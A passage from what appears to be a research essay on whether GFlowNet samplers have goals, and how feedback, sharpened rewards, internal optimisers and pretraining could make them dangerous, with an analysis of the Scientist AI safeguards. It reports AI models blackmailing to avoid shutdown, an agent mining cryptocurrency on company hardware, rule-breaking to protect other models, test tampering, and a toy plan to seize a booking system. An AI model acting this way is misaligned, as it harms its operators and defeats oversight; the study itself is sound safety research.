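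By the symmetry criterion, the biologist's sampler has no goal. It produces "both" most often because the data support it. The chemist's sampler favours expensive compounds, though nothing she has observed requires this. On a strict reading, even this is not yet a preference about the environment, because a printed formula changes nothing until somebody makes the compound. But it is the same kind of choice as the double weight in the classifier.

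With the same backward policy, the two trained samplers have identical forward policies. They therefore score the same 0.146 nats on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, respond in the same way to a push into state b, and have the same odds of being an agent in Orseau and colleagues' test. Retraining them after changing the reward for "both" from 4 to 1 also changes them in the same way. No test that uses only the policy and the reward function can distinguish them.

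A test can separate them if it varies whatever sets the reward. A new measurement of the cell changes only the biologist's rewards, and a fall in the price of a compound changes only the chemist's. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment, but here it needs a larger graph than the one we drew earlier for the sampler. It also requires access to the people or programs that calculate the reward.

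### Doubling the reward for "b"

Suppose that after maintenance, the biologist's sampler has a reward of 2 for "b" instead of 1. The total reward rises to 9, and the sampler produces the four hypotheses with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. The share of "b" has risen from 1/8 to 2/9, just as it did in the classifier with the double weight. This change could have several causes.

| Why the reward for "b" doubled | How often "b" is true in such cases |
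|---|---|
| A new measurement is twice as probable under "b" as under the other hypotheses | 2/9 |
| The prior came from records that had missed half of the "b" cases | 2/9 |
| The developers want the laboratory to study "b" more often | 1/8 |

An observer who sees only the samples can't tell these apart. The second row also shows that a double weight may correct a fault in the data rather than express a preference. Bengio and colleagues write that the weight is applied "artificially", and their example depends largely on that word.

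An observer who can find out which hypotheses were true can learn more. If the developers doubled the reward because they like "b", the sampler's probabilities no longer match the facts, and each resolved case gives on average 0.031 nats of evidence for the original probabilities over the new ones. About a hundred cases would give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the original probabilities. But a faulty measurement would produce the same mismatch, so to tell a preference from a mistake, the observer would also have to know where the factor of two came from.

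### Why inference and control look alike

It is no accident that one set of numbers can express either evidence or value. Rudolf Kalman found an early version of the connection in the paper that introduced the Kalman filter, a method for estimating the state of a moving system from noisy measurements. The equations for the best estimate had the same form as those for the cheapest way to steer the system. His version worked only for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. Todorov (2008), in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, traced the difficulty to the quantities that Kalman had matched, and replaced them with a more general rule:

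$$r(x,t)\propto e^{-v(x,t)} .$$

Here $v(x,t)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $x$ at time $t$ onwards, and $r(x,t)$ is the probability of all later measurements given that state. The rule holds if the cost of a state is minus the log of the probability of the measurement there, and if the controller also incurs a cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's controlled and uncontrolled steps. An unlikely measurement in the estimation problem therefore corresponds to a high-cost state in the control problem. Control problems are the larger class, because only some of them have this form.

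The four-hypothesis sampler has it. We can picture a builder that picks every step at random, and a lamp that may light up when it finishes. The lamp lights with probability 1/4 after "neither", 1 after "a", 1/2 after "b" and 1 after "both". To get these numbers, we divide each reward by how often random steps build that hypothesis, then scale the results so that the largest is 1. The problem is to infer what the builder probably did, given that the lamp lit up.

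| State | Probability that the lamp will light | Next step, given that it does |
|---|---|---|
| start | 2/3 | stop 1/8, add a 1/2, add b 3/8 |
| a | 1 | stop 1/2, add b 1/2 |
| b | 3/4 | stop 1/3, add a 2/3 |

The last column is the trained sampler's forward policy, so we can derive the policy by inference alone, about a builder with no aims.

We can also treat the lamp as a sign of success. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), Sergey Levine adds to each step a variable that is 1 if the step is "optimal", which has probability $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the step's reward. Inferring the actions, given that every step was optimal, then yields the soft-optimal policy. In our example the rewards would be the logs of the lamp's probabilities: −1.39, 0, −0.69 and 0. In Todorov's formulation, the sampler incurs an average penalty of 0.26 nats for the states it reaches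 and 0.146 for departing from random steps. These total 0.405, or $-\log\tfrac23$, as the rule requires. The 0.146 is also the sampler's goal-directedness score, which we could equally describe as the amount by which the lamp changes our beliefs about the builder's path.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that "inference" here means a computation, not statistical inference. Nobody learns anything about the world by assuming that a plan succeeded. The duality therefore shows only that the same calculation works for both preferences and evidence, not that a preference is a kind of evidence.

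The two calculations give different answers when steps have random effects. Suppose the builder can take a safe step, after which the lamp lights with probability 1/2, or a gamble. The gamble is equally likely to lead to a state where the lamp always lights or to one where it lights once in a hundred times. The lamp therefore lights with probability 0.505 after the gamble, so if we see it lit, we should infer that the builder gambled with probability of about 1/2. A policy that copied this inference would gamble too much, because the inference counts good luck as if it could be chosen. Levine corrects this by holding the probabilities of the random effects fixed and choosing only the actions. The corrected policy gambles one time in six. For a GFlowNet on an ordinary construction graph, where adding a always adds a, the two calculations agree.

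The ambiguity also affects ordinary expected-utility maximisers. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) describes how to move part of an agent's utilities into its probabilities without changing any choice. For example, one can multiply the probability of each outcome by $1+u$, where $u$ is its utility, rescale the probabilities to add up to one, and divide the utility by $1+u$. An expected utility of $m$ then becomes $m/(1+m)$, which preserves every ranking. The average rewards of our trained and untrained samplers, 2.75 and 2.17, would become 0.73 and 0.68.

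Lionel Levine (2026) concludes in *Math for AI safety* that we can't infer both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, since many pairs fit. If we know one of the two, we can say much more about the other. For example, if an auditor knew that the evidence justified rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 4 for the sampler but found 1, 2, 2 and 4, they could isolate the unexplained factor of two on "b". Developers could make this easier by storing the prior, the likelihood and any other factor separately, instead of only their product.

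### Direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* applies this distinction to states that nobody could put into words, such as patterns of activity in a sensory system, so it can apply to a system that isn't conscious and doesn't use language.

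The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man has butter on his list and buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

Our two samplers are like the two lists. If "both" turns out to be false in most such cells, the biologist should correct her rewards. If the chemist's warehouse holds too little of the most valuable compound, she should make more of that compound. The frozen sampler neither corrects rewards nor makes compounds, so its table of probabilities has a direction of fit only because of how people use it. Training doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since in both it fits the sampler to the reward.

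The chemist should correct her price list when prices change, but this does not make her rewards beliefs, because her sampler's frequencies do not estimate anything about the market. If her sampler produces "both" half of the time, this only determines how often she will consider that compound, whereas the same frequency from the biologist's sampler is an estimate that can be wrong.

### Is a simplicity prior a preference?

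Bengio and colleagues describe a goal as an arbitrary choice of what to value, but a Bayesian prior can also involve an arbitrary choice. In their proposal, a theory's prior probability depends on the number of bits needed to state it in "some chosen language". Suppose a laboratory that studies b every day adopts a language whose expression for b is one bit shorter. The prior weight of "b" doubles from 2 to 4, and its reward rises from 1 to 2. The double weight and the developers' wish produced the same change. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of language is an important question, and that it remains open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories.

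Enough data can overwhelm a prior, but that doesn't distinguish a prior from a preference. One new measurement that is half as probable under "b" as under its rivals would cancel the saved bit, which limits the harm. The same measurement would also cancel a factor of two that the developers had added because they liked "b".

A more convincing answer relies on the word "environmental" in the criterion. A language with a short expression for b makes the sampler more likely to guess that b is at work, but it doesn't make a world where b is at work better than one where it isn't. If the guess is wrong, the biologist has a reason to change it. So the prior has a belief's direction of fit, though perhaps that of a biased belief.

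This seems right to us about the sampler in isolation, but it is less reassuring once a laboratory acts on the samples, because the laboratory will run more experiments on b whether the cause was a bias or a wish. A developer could also choose a language because it favours the conclusion she wants. Developers could guard against this by fixing the language before anyone knows which hypotheses it favours, and by repeating the calculation in several reasonable languages. If the share of "b" varies between 1/8 and 2/9 across languages, users should know that the data don't settle the share.

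### Classifications and moves

Another objection is that the criterion depends on labels. By the criterion, a classifier that grades chess moves by the probability that they lead to a win has no goal if it is trained purely on log likelihood from records of past games. Relabeling its highest grade as "the move to play" changes nothing inside the classifier, but the program now plays chess, perhaps very well, and a chess-playing AI is Bengio and colleagues' own example of a goal-directed system.

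The same reinterpretation works for the biologist's sampler. If a and b were two drugs and a nurse read each printed hypothesis as a prescription, the sampler would become a treatment policy that gives both drugs to half of the patients.

One reply is that a player who wants to lose can use the classifier just as well, by playing the move with the lowest grade. The preference for winning comes from the rule that picks the move with the highest grade. Together, the classifier and this rule prefer one outcome to another, and Bengio and colleagues accept that people can build agents this way. They say that a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals, but that suitable surrounding code can use it in a goal-directed way.

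The reply also considers what would happen if the consequences changed. If somebody rewired the board to play the worst-graded move, retraining the classifier on the old records would leave its grades unchanged, because they depend on the records and not on what the board does. A program trained to win on the rewired board would learn to reverse its grades. So the two again differ under the causal definition, and the difference doesn't depend on labels.

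The objection still has some force, because a frozen chess policy wouldn't reverse its grades either. With the weights fixed, the grader and the player can be the same function, and it is hard to see how one could have a goal that the other lacks. The distinction Bengio and colleagues want therefore depends on how a system is trained and used. To establish that a GFlowNet lacks goals, developers have to show that its reward follows the evidence and that nothing adjusts the reward according to the effects of its outputs. They can't establish this just by inspecting the finished network and calling its outputs hypotheses.

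### Active inference

One research tradition makes the overlap between belief and preference the centre of its account of agency. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes perception and action as two ways of reducing surprise. An agent has beliefs about hidden states of the world and a goal distribution $g$ over the observations it would like to receive. Lionel Levine's example is a creature that strongly "expects" a body temperature of 37°C. It finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. He writes the quantity that such an agent keeps low, the expected free energy of a policy $\pi$, as

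$$\mathcal F(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[-\log g(x_t)\big]-\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t).$$

The first term is the average surprise of the observations $x_t$, measured against the goal. The second is the information these observations are expected to give about the hidden states $z_t$. The first term alone would make the agent maximise expected utility, with $\log g$ as the utility, and the second makes it also value gaining information.

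Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, turn this into a test for AI agency. They require actions to follow from beliefs and desires, be rational given the system's model of the world, and be explainable in terms of its internal states. They argue that active inference keeps the two directions of fit apart because it represents beliefs as probabilities of hidden states and desires as prior probabilities of observations. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) argues instead that active inference biases the agent's world model towards the outcomes it prefers, while control as inference leaves the model unbiased by using a separate variable for success. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, considers the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary. For a hypothesis sampler, we side with the 2020 paper, because a model that mixes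 in preferences can't give the biologist an unbiased posterior.

None of these papers applies the theory to GFlowNets, so we applied it to the example, with the posterior as $g$ and the finished hypothesis as the only observation. The sampler's average surprise is 1.21 nats. Observing the finished hypothesis also removes all 1.21 nats of uncertainty about what the sampler would build, so the expected free energy is zero. The formula here reduces to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the samples and $g$, which cannot be lower than zero, so by this calculation the GFlowNet is a perfect active-inference agent. A policy that always builds "both" has an expected free energy of 0.69 nats.

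The result changes if we define a policy as a fixed sequence of actions, as Wilson and colleagues do. The outcome of each sequence is then certain, so observing it gives no information. Building "both" has the lowest score, 0.69, compared with 1.39 for "a" and 2.08 for each of the other two, so the agent should always build "both" and the sampler fails.

Wilson and colleagues' wider requirements are harder for the frozen sampler to meet. It receives no observations from the world, so it has no beliefs to update while it runs and no desired observations to seek. Its posterior is over mechanisms in a cell, and we stipulated that this posterior was a goal distribution, just as we did when we relabelled grades as moves.

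### Empowerment

To measure degrees of agency, Wilson and colleagues use empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a system's actions could carry about what it observes next:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;O).$$

$A$ is the action, $O$ is the observation that follows, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Empowerment is zero if every action has the same result, and $\log n$ if $n$ actions have results that never overlap.

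Wilson and colleagues illustrate empowerment with a small maze. An agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows which side has cheese and which has an electric shock. If it goes left or right, it is trapped there and sees the same thing forever. At first the agent expects cheese or a shock with equal probability on either side, so those two actions count as one and its empowerment is 1 bit. In a trap, its empowerment is 0. After it sees the cue, all three actions have distinct results, and its empowerment rises to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Wilson and colleagues describe these levels as intermediate, zero and high agency. But the figures depend on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the same maze, observations also include the agent's position, and empowerment is at its maximum from the start.

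The sampler's empowerment depends on the choice of observation in the same way. Here an action is a complete construction path.

| What we observe | Empowerment (nats) |
|---|---|
| the finished hypothesis | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| whether the laboratory stimulates its cells, if it does so exactly when it reads "both" | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| the same, if it does so on 51% of days after "both" and 50% of other days | 0.00005 |
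| a world that the output never reaches | 0 |

There are five paths but only four distinguishable results, so the first value is $\log 4$. With thirty mechanisms, the first value would be about 20.8 nats and the last would still be zero. Empowerment measures how much influence the output could have. The third row shows an advantage over MacDermott and colleagues' score, which was 0.059 nats for the laboratory's response whether its staff followed the output strictly or almost ignored it.

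It therefore fits the pillar of affordances well but gives no information about goals. The biologist's sampler, the chemist's sampler and an untrained network all have the same values in the table. Wilson and colleagues call this version "potential" empowerment and contrast it with an "actual" version that accounts for preferences. A footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball anywhere, but one who wants to score has only one real option. On the actual version, an agent that always takes the same route to "both" scores zero, while our sampler scores 1.21 nats because its choices vary. This would rank the maximiser below the sampler, but a measure of goal-directedness should do the reverse.

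## When a sampler that meets a criterion becomes dangerous

The biologist's sampler meets several criteria of agency, but only inside a graph of partly built hypotheses, so it harms nobody. Six changes to the sampler or its use could make it dangerous. Developers have ordinary reasons to make some of these changes, and others can happen without anyone choosing them.

### Rewards that depend on results in the world

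The sampler's outputs cannot change its reward until a laboratory feeds results back into it. In the earlier stimulated-cell example, one round of refitting raised the share of "both" from 1/2 to 2/3.

The effect compounds from round to round. Suppose the laboratory draws four hypotheses a round, and each stimulated culture multiplies the reward for "both" by $\sqrt2$. If each round produces the average number of stimulated cultures, the share of "both" rises from 0.50 to 0.67, then 0.83, then 0.94.

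This drift comes from a modelling mistake, and including the stimulant in the model would stop it. A worse case is training on how well predictions turn out after release, because the problem then arises without any mistake. Suppose a program reports the probability that both mechanisms will be at work in tomorrow's culture. If it reports more than 0.6, the staff add the stimulant, which raises the true probability from 0.5 to 0.95. Reports of 0.5 and 0.95 are therefore both correct, but the average log score is −0.69 for the first and −0.20 for the second, since a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. Training on the outcomes would push the program towards reporting 0.95, which makes the staff add the stimulant.

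Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2025 Scientist AI proposal that making the world more predictable might be a good way to maximise long-term accuracy. Their 2026 safety case adds a less obvious version of this problem. If developers save several versions of a network and keep the one with the lowest error after release, they also select for influence, even though no weight update used the outcome.

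Of the criteria, the causal definition best captures this change, because the policy now responds to what the laboratory does with the output. We have little evidence of how much harm this feedback does in practice. The molecule-design loop that Jain and colleagues described has such feedback, but it comes from a simulation that a proposed molecule can't alter. The example shows that people build such loops, but it is little evidence of whether the loops steer anything.

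### Plans and self-fulfilling predictions

Keeping outcomes out of training doesn't determine which of two correct predictions a program should make. Bengio and colleagues give a toy example in which a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. A program predicts the probability of a move up, and the true probability equals the prediction whenever the prediction is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every prediction in that range is correct.

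Now suppose a program predicts 3/4 when the number is below 10, 1/4 when it is above 10, and 1/2 when it is 10. By our arithmetic, the program brings the number to 10 in 20 steps on average, and after that the number is within 1 of 10 about 78% of the time. Accuracy tests would not detect a problem, but a goal-directedness score with the number as its target would, because a preference for 10 predicts the program's choices well.

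The safety case is meant to exclude such programs by requiring "consequence invariance", under which training must treat equally probable futures alike. Swapping up and down turns each possible future into an equally probable one, so an invariant program must have mirror-image biases. If it is biased upwards at −5, it must be biased downwards by the same amount at 5. The program that heads for 10 is biased upwards at both, so it fails. A program that pulls the number towards 0 passes, since 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues concede that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has. They also apply the requirement to the training process rather than to every network it produces along the way, because a half-trained network will almost certainly have lopsided errors.

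A GFlowNet can also build plans instead of explanations. In the research cycle described in the 2025 proposal, a GFlowNet would sample experiments, favouring those that should reveal most about which theory is right. A second network would estimate that information from simulated outcomes, so no real result would enter the reward. But a laboratory may carry out the sampled experiments. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a generator might propose tampering with its sources of information. They would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and use the Scientist AI itself to screen for dangerous ones.

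Even a little optimisation can make a bad plan common. Suppose there are 1,000 plans for finishing a study on time. In 999 of them, the staff wait their turn for the equipment, and each plan has a 1% chance of success. In the other, a program takes over the booking system, and the chance of success is 90%. A GFlowNet whose reward is the chance of success would propose the takeover in about 8% of its samples, compared with 0.1% for a random choice. It would do so because the takeover is more likely to succeed, even though nobody gave it a preference for controlling the booking system.

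By the symmetry criterion, this sampler has a goal, and Turner and colleagues' results about keeping options open apply to it in their ordinary sense. As with the chemist's sampler, though, we can't tell this from the policy and the numbers in the reward.

### Sharpened rewards

An 8% share still leaves most of the samples harmless. Developers can change this by raising the reward to a power $\beta$ before training. Bengio and colleagues, who propose the GFlowNet as a non-agentic component, note that changing this "temperature" can turn GFlowNets into approximate combinatorial optimisers. They mention this while discussing how to find short explanations that reduce uncertainty, so they also have a use for the sharpened version.

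The next table shows how sharpening affects the four-hypothesis sampler and the invented plans. The reward-seeking score is Everitt and colleagues' measure, which is 0 for a sampler that takes random steps and 1 for one that always builds "both".

| Power β | Share of "both" | Score for reward-seeking | Share of the takeover plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
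| 3 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.999 |

Squaring the reward is enough to make the sampler usually propose the takeover. For the biologist, it also means the samples no longer follow the posterior, which gives "both" a probability of only 0.50. Errors in the reward are amplified too, since an error that doubles one reward multiplies its odds by $2^\beta$, which is 8 when $\beta=3$.

All three samplers in the table are soft-optimal, so the soft-optimality criterion can't distinguish them, but the measure of reward-seeking and MEG do.

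Reassuringly, sharpening the reward does not break ties. If two plans share the highest reward, a perfectly trained sampler proposes them equally often at any value of $\beta$, whereas an ordinary reward maximiser may settle on either one. Researchers who want varied solutions can therefore use a very sharp reward and still prefer a GFlowNet.

### Hypotheses that training misses

A trained GFlowNet can miss a large part of its target distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that GFlowNets avoid mode collapse "by construction", meaning that they don't settle on a few good outputs and neglect the others. This is true of the target distribution, but not always of the trained network.

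*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Laajil and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of 100 states. At each state the sampler can stop or move on. The reward is 101 for stopping at either end and 1 for stopping anywhere else, so a perfect sampler would stop at each end about a third of the time. An untrained network that stops half of the time at every state reaches the far end with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Training lowers this probability at first, because the network soon learns to stop at the near end. When it trained only on its own samples, it needed about 190,000 of them to find the far end, and it still hadn't converged after 200,000.

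To fix this, Malek and colleagues add a helper GFlowNet. Its reward is the original reward plus a multiple of the main network's loss, so it produces more of the paths that the main network gets wrong. The main network then trains on samples from both. On a 128-by-128 grid, the helper cut the average error from 91.6 to 8.3 millionths. In another task, where the networks had to produce balanced strings of 32 brackets, the probability they gave to such strings was off by 0.92 without the helper and by 0.02 with it.

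The results are uneven, though. With 24 brackets, plain training was off by only 0.01 and found 15,309 different balanced strings in 16,000 samples, about twice as many as with the helper. The published figures for plain training are identical at 16 and 32 brackets, which may be a copying error.

The helper made little difference in learning causal graphs, the task closest to hypothesis sampling. For graphs with 13 variables, Malek and colleagues report that plain training scored 0.56 at telling real arrows from absent ones and training with the helper scored 0.57, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. These results give no reason to think that researchers have solved the problem for hypothesis samplers. They also don't prove that training failed, since the data may not have been enough to identify the arrows.

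In the four-hypothesis example, suppose training never tries "both". The loss can then fall to zero on every path that training does try, even though the estimated total reward is 4 instead of 8 and the sampler produces "a" half of the time. The MEG score rises from 0.146 to 0.58 nats, so someone who relied on it could easily mistake a failure of training for a stronger goal.

A gap like this can do harm even if the sampler has no goal. If a and b were drugs and "both" were a fatal interaction between them, the sampler would give the interaction a probability of zero. The guarantee in the 2026 safety case does not cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes of this kind. Bengio and colleagues had suggested two partial remedies in 2025, giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed and putting margins of error around its probabilities. Incomplete training matters to the question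 of agency because something other than the evidence then determines the output, perhaps only the network's random starting weights.

### An optimiser inside the network

It might also be a search process that training has produced inside the network. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility for machine learning in general in 2019. A network that has to solve many different problems may develop an optimiser with its own objective, which agrees with the training loss on the training data but not everywhere else.

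The argument applies to a GFlowNet only if the network is large enough to represent a search, and if searching reduces the loss with fewer resources than learning the pattern of the flows. The internal objective must also concern something beyond the current hypothesis, since an optimiser that only looked for good hypotheses would just be a better sampler. The network must also be able to detect when departing from its target would serve that objective.

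The policy in our example consists of four numbers and can't contain a search. A sampler over thirty mechanisms has to approximate sums over a billion hypotheses, and searching for promising completions might well help it do so. Concluding that such a sampler would also have an objective about the world is much harder to justify, because a hypothesis sampler's inputs and loss need not refer to the sampler's effects.

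Malek and colleagues, like Tiapkin and He in their earlier comparisons, measured what the networks sampled, not how they computed it. Those experiments neither show an internal optimiser in a GFlowNet nor rule one out. Behavioural criteria would also struggle to detect one, since it could match the target until it received an unusual input. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal computations as well.

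The 2025 proposal's main reply is that an inference network never has enough computing power for its task, so any capacity it devoted to a hidden plan would cost it accuracy elsewhere. The 2026 safety case goes further and proves a bound:

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by their loss and define $R_{\text{shell}}$ as the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training can raise that share.

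They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful outcome required the predictor to understate the danger on 40 separate questions, and a random predictor with the same loss did so on each with probability 1/10. If these errors were independent, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be $10^{-40}$. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of all predictors.

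The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks doesn't show that training will avoid them, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare and training finds them anyway. The bound allows for this by comparing only predictors with a similar loss. But an internal optimiser could produce all 40 errors through a single mechanism. If search also helped the network to predict, training might favour networks that contain such a mechanism, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be enormous. The theorem assumes that it isn't, on the grounds that no training signal rewards the harmful outcome, so training could find dangerous predictors only by accident. That seems reasonable to us as a default, but it doesn't address the concern that an internal optimiser could arise as a side effect of training for prediction.

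### Language models with goals from pretraining

A language model may have acquired goal-directed habits before any GFlowNet training starts. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, calls this "implicit agency" in *Goals Without Authors*. The term means agent-like behaviour that nobody designed into a system, unlike the explicit agency of a program that keeps a model acting until a task is done. LawZero says that a model that learns to continue human text also learns to imitate people who have goals, and that reinforcement learning then makes it behave more like a coherent agent.

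LawZero cites Alibaba's report that one of its AI agents connected to an outside address and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. It also cites experiments in which several models resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. It grants that parts of these experiments were contrived, and that a Claude model stopped blackmailing after researchers told it to put ethical principles first. The evidence that models sometimes behave like agents with unwanted goals is therefore fairly good. The evidence that pretraining is the source is weaker because, as LawZero acknowledges, these studies mostly didn't trace the behaviour to a cause. *AI Safety* (2026) says only that imitated human drives could explain some of it, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other models.

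This matters for GFlowNets because researchers now use the trajectory balance loss to train language models. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to answer questions in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives that answer. They report an average improvement of 10.0% on mathematics tests over GRPO, a common reward-maximising method, with more varied solutions.

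The rewards are rescaled within each group of answers, and $\beta$ is set to 15. If half of the answers in a group are right, right answers get a reward of +1 and wrong ones get −1, so the target multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. Right answers still keep the proportions among themselves that they had in the pretrained model.

Matching a distribution also preserves bad habits, though it limits how far they can spread. Suppose a pretrained model tampers with the test in 1% of its answers, which always pass, and 20% of its other answers pass honestly. A perfectly trained sampler with a sharp reward for passing would tamper in about 5% of its answers, because tampering makes up that share of the pretrained model's passing answers. Pure reward maximisation would allow any share from 0 to 100%, since both kinds of passing answer earn the same reward.

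The causal test can help here. If developers change the reward and retrain the model, any behaviour that persists probably comes from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A score that measures only how well the model pursues the reward would not detect such behaviour.

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to models with 235 billion parameters. They first examined the small network that FlowRL trains to estimate the total reward, and found that replacing its output with random numbers slightly raised accuracy, from 35.6% to 36.2%. When a model trains on its own answers and these are equally long, an error in the estimated total cancels out of the average weight update and only adds noise. But the noise was severe, and FlowRL's gradients exploded in 55 of 421 training steps. GFlowRL instead estimates the total from each batch of answers, which removed the explosions.

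Liu and colleagues keep the pretrained model in the target and say that their formula describes the distribution training should reach but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) trains language models that produce text by gradually removing noise, and it also anchors training to a reference model. Good test results can't show whether any of these models samples in proportion to its target, because a model could also score well by giving one correct answer every time.

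LawZero's long-term design avoids pretrained language models. Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor from scratch on a dataset that separates facts from claims, so that "the Earth is flat" appears as something a named source said. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the predictor is trained to estimate whether a statement is true instead of which words come next. In the short term, however, the 2025 proposal plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails, which screen other systems' actions, and to use GFlowNet methods to generate their explanations. Those guardrails could inherit whatever implicit agency the original models have.

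### The safeguards in the Scientist AI proposal

Section 3.7 of the 2025 proposal sets out five safeguards against emergent agency. The table gives our reading of what each is good for.

| Safeguard | Hazard it addresses | Does it assume that training has converged? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective isolated from the world | rewards that depend on results | No. It applies at every training step. |
| Unique solution | freedom to choose among several correct outputs | Yes. Only the exact minimum of the loss is unique. |
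| Counterfactual queries | self-fulfilling predictions | Yes. The network must be accurate about situations that never occurred. |
| No persistent state | hidden plans that span many queries | No. It is a property of the program. |
| Prior against hidden agendas | theories that contain hidden goals | Yes. The prior binds the network only as far as the network matches the posterior. |

Isolation is the strongest of these, because developers can check it by tracing where the training data come from. But it rules out feedback only within a training run. The 2026 safety case lets later datasets include observations of what earlier predictions caused. The laboratory's drift towards "both" could therefore return from one run to the next, unless the new model correctly represented the earlier predictions as causes. Bengio and colleagues do require the predictor to represent its own released predictions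 this way.

Uniqueness fails more easily. In the four-hypothesis example, a sampler that produces "both" 57% of the time and one that produces it 43% of the time can be equally far from the posterior, at about 0.01 nats each. The evidence doesn't favor either sampler, so a hidden preference could determine which one results. A learned backward policy also leaves the route undetermined, but this matters only if someone can see the route. Uniqueness also fails when a question assumes something impossible, because the conditional probability is then undefined. The proposal would reject such questions.

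A counterfactual query would deal with the stimulated culture. If the biologist asks how probable "both" would be if nobody read the answer, the only correct reply is 0.5. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this approach for training in *The Scientist AI*. They would ask, for many values of $q$, what the probability would be if the program answered $q$. If several answers were self-consistent, they could pick the one that commits least about the future. They describe evaluating such questions accurately as an open problem.

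Removing memory between queries offers only limited protection. The program that steers a number to 10 needs no memory, because it sees the current number and applies the same rule each time. In a long text, the part already written can also serve as memory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent could work out its situation from the query, and they would keep references to the AI out of queries where possible.

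The prior assigns lower probability to theories with hidden goals because goals take extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. But an internal optimiser would be in the network's weights rather than in a theory, so only the argument about scarce computing power applies to it directly.

None of the five safeguards prevents a developer from sharpening the reward or starting from a pretrained language model. Under the proposal, guardrails and the choice of training data have to address these design decisions.

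LawZero's later design changes which component has to be trustworthy. Fornasiere and colleagues divide the system into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns the probabilities. They require strict neutrality only from the estimator. A GFlowNet that samples explanations would belong in the generator, so the design can tolerate some agency in that sampler.

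The mathematics supports this up to a point. Suppose the generator proposes a statement $z$ as relevant to a question $y$. The estimator $Q$ then averages over whether $z$ is true:

$$\sum_z Q(z)\,Q(y\mid z)=Q(y).$$

If the estimator's probabilities are mutually consistent, the average is the same whichever statement the generator picks, so a manipulative generator gains nothing. If training is incomplete, the probabilities can be inconsistent, and the generator could change the answer by choosing statements that expose the inconsistency. Explanations shown to users also remain a side channel.

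### Harmless structure or an early sign

Formal agency over an internal graph is arguably harmless, because the sampler's output changes nothing in the world unless somebody acts on it. A loaded die and a line of best fit also meet some of the criteria, so meeting a criterion is little reason for concern.

The opposing view rests on how easily developers can redirect the method. The same loss trains a sampler of hypotheses, experiments or computer code, and sometimes the only difference is the file that defines the reward. Researchers applied the method to drug-like molecules in 2021 and to language models with 235 billion parameters in 2026, because they wanted varied solutions to hard problems. The safety programme is also moving towards agents. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, says that Bengio now believes he can turn the honest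 predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice and worry that it may arrive too late to matter.

We think the first view is right about an isolated, frozen hypothesis sampler, but we agree with the second that developers are likely to use the method for other things. Meeting a criterion is a poor early sign of such uses. Turning the biologist's four hypotheses into four plans with the same rewards would leave the sampler's MEG score over its outputs unchanged, yet the score would quadruple if training merely missed the hypothesis "both". To notice the change from hypotheses to plans, which is the more dangerous one, someone has to record what the outputs are, who acts on them and where the reward comes from.
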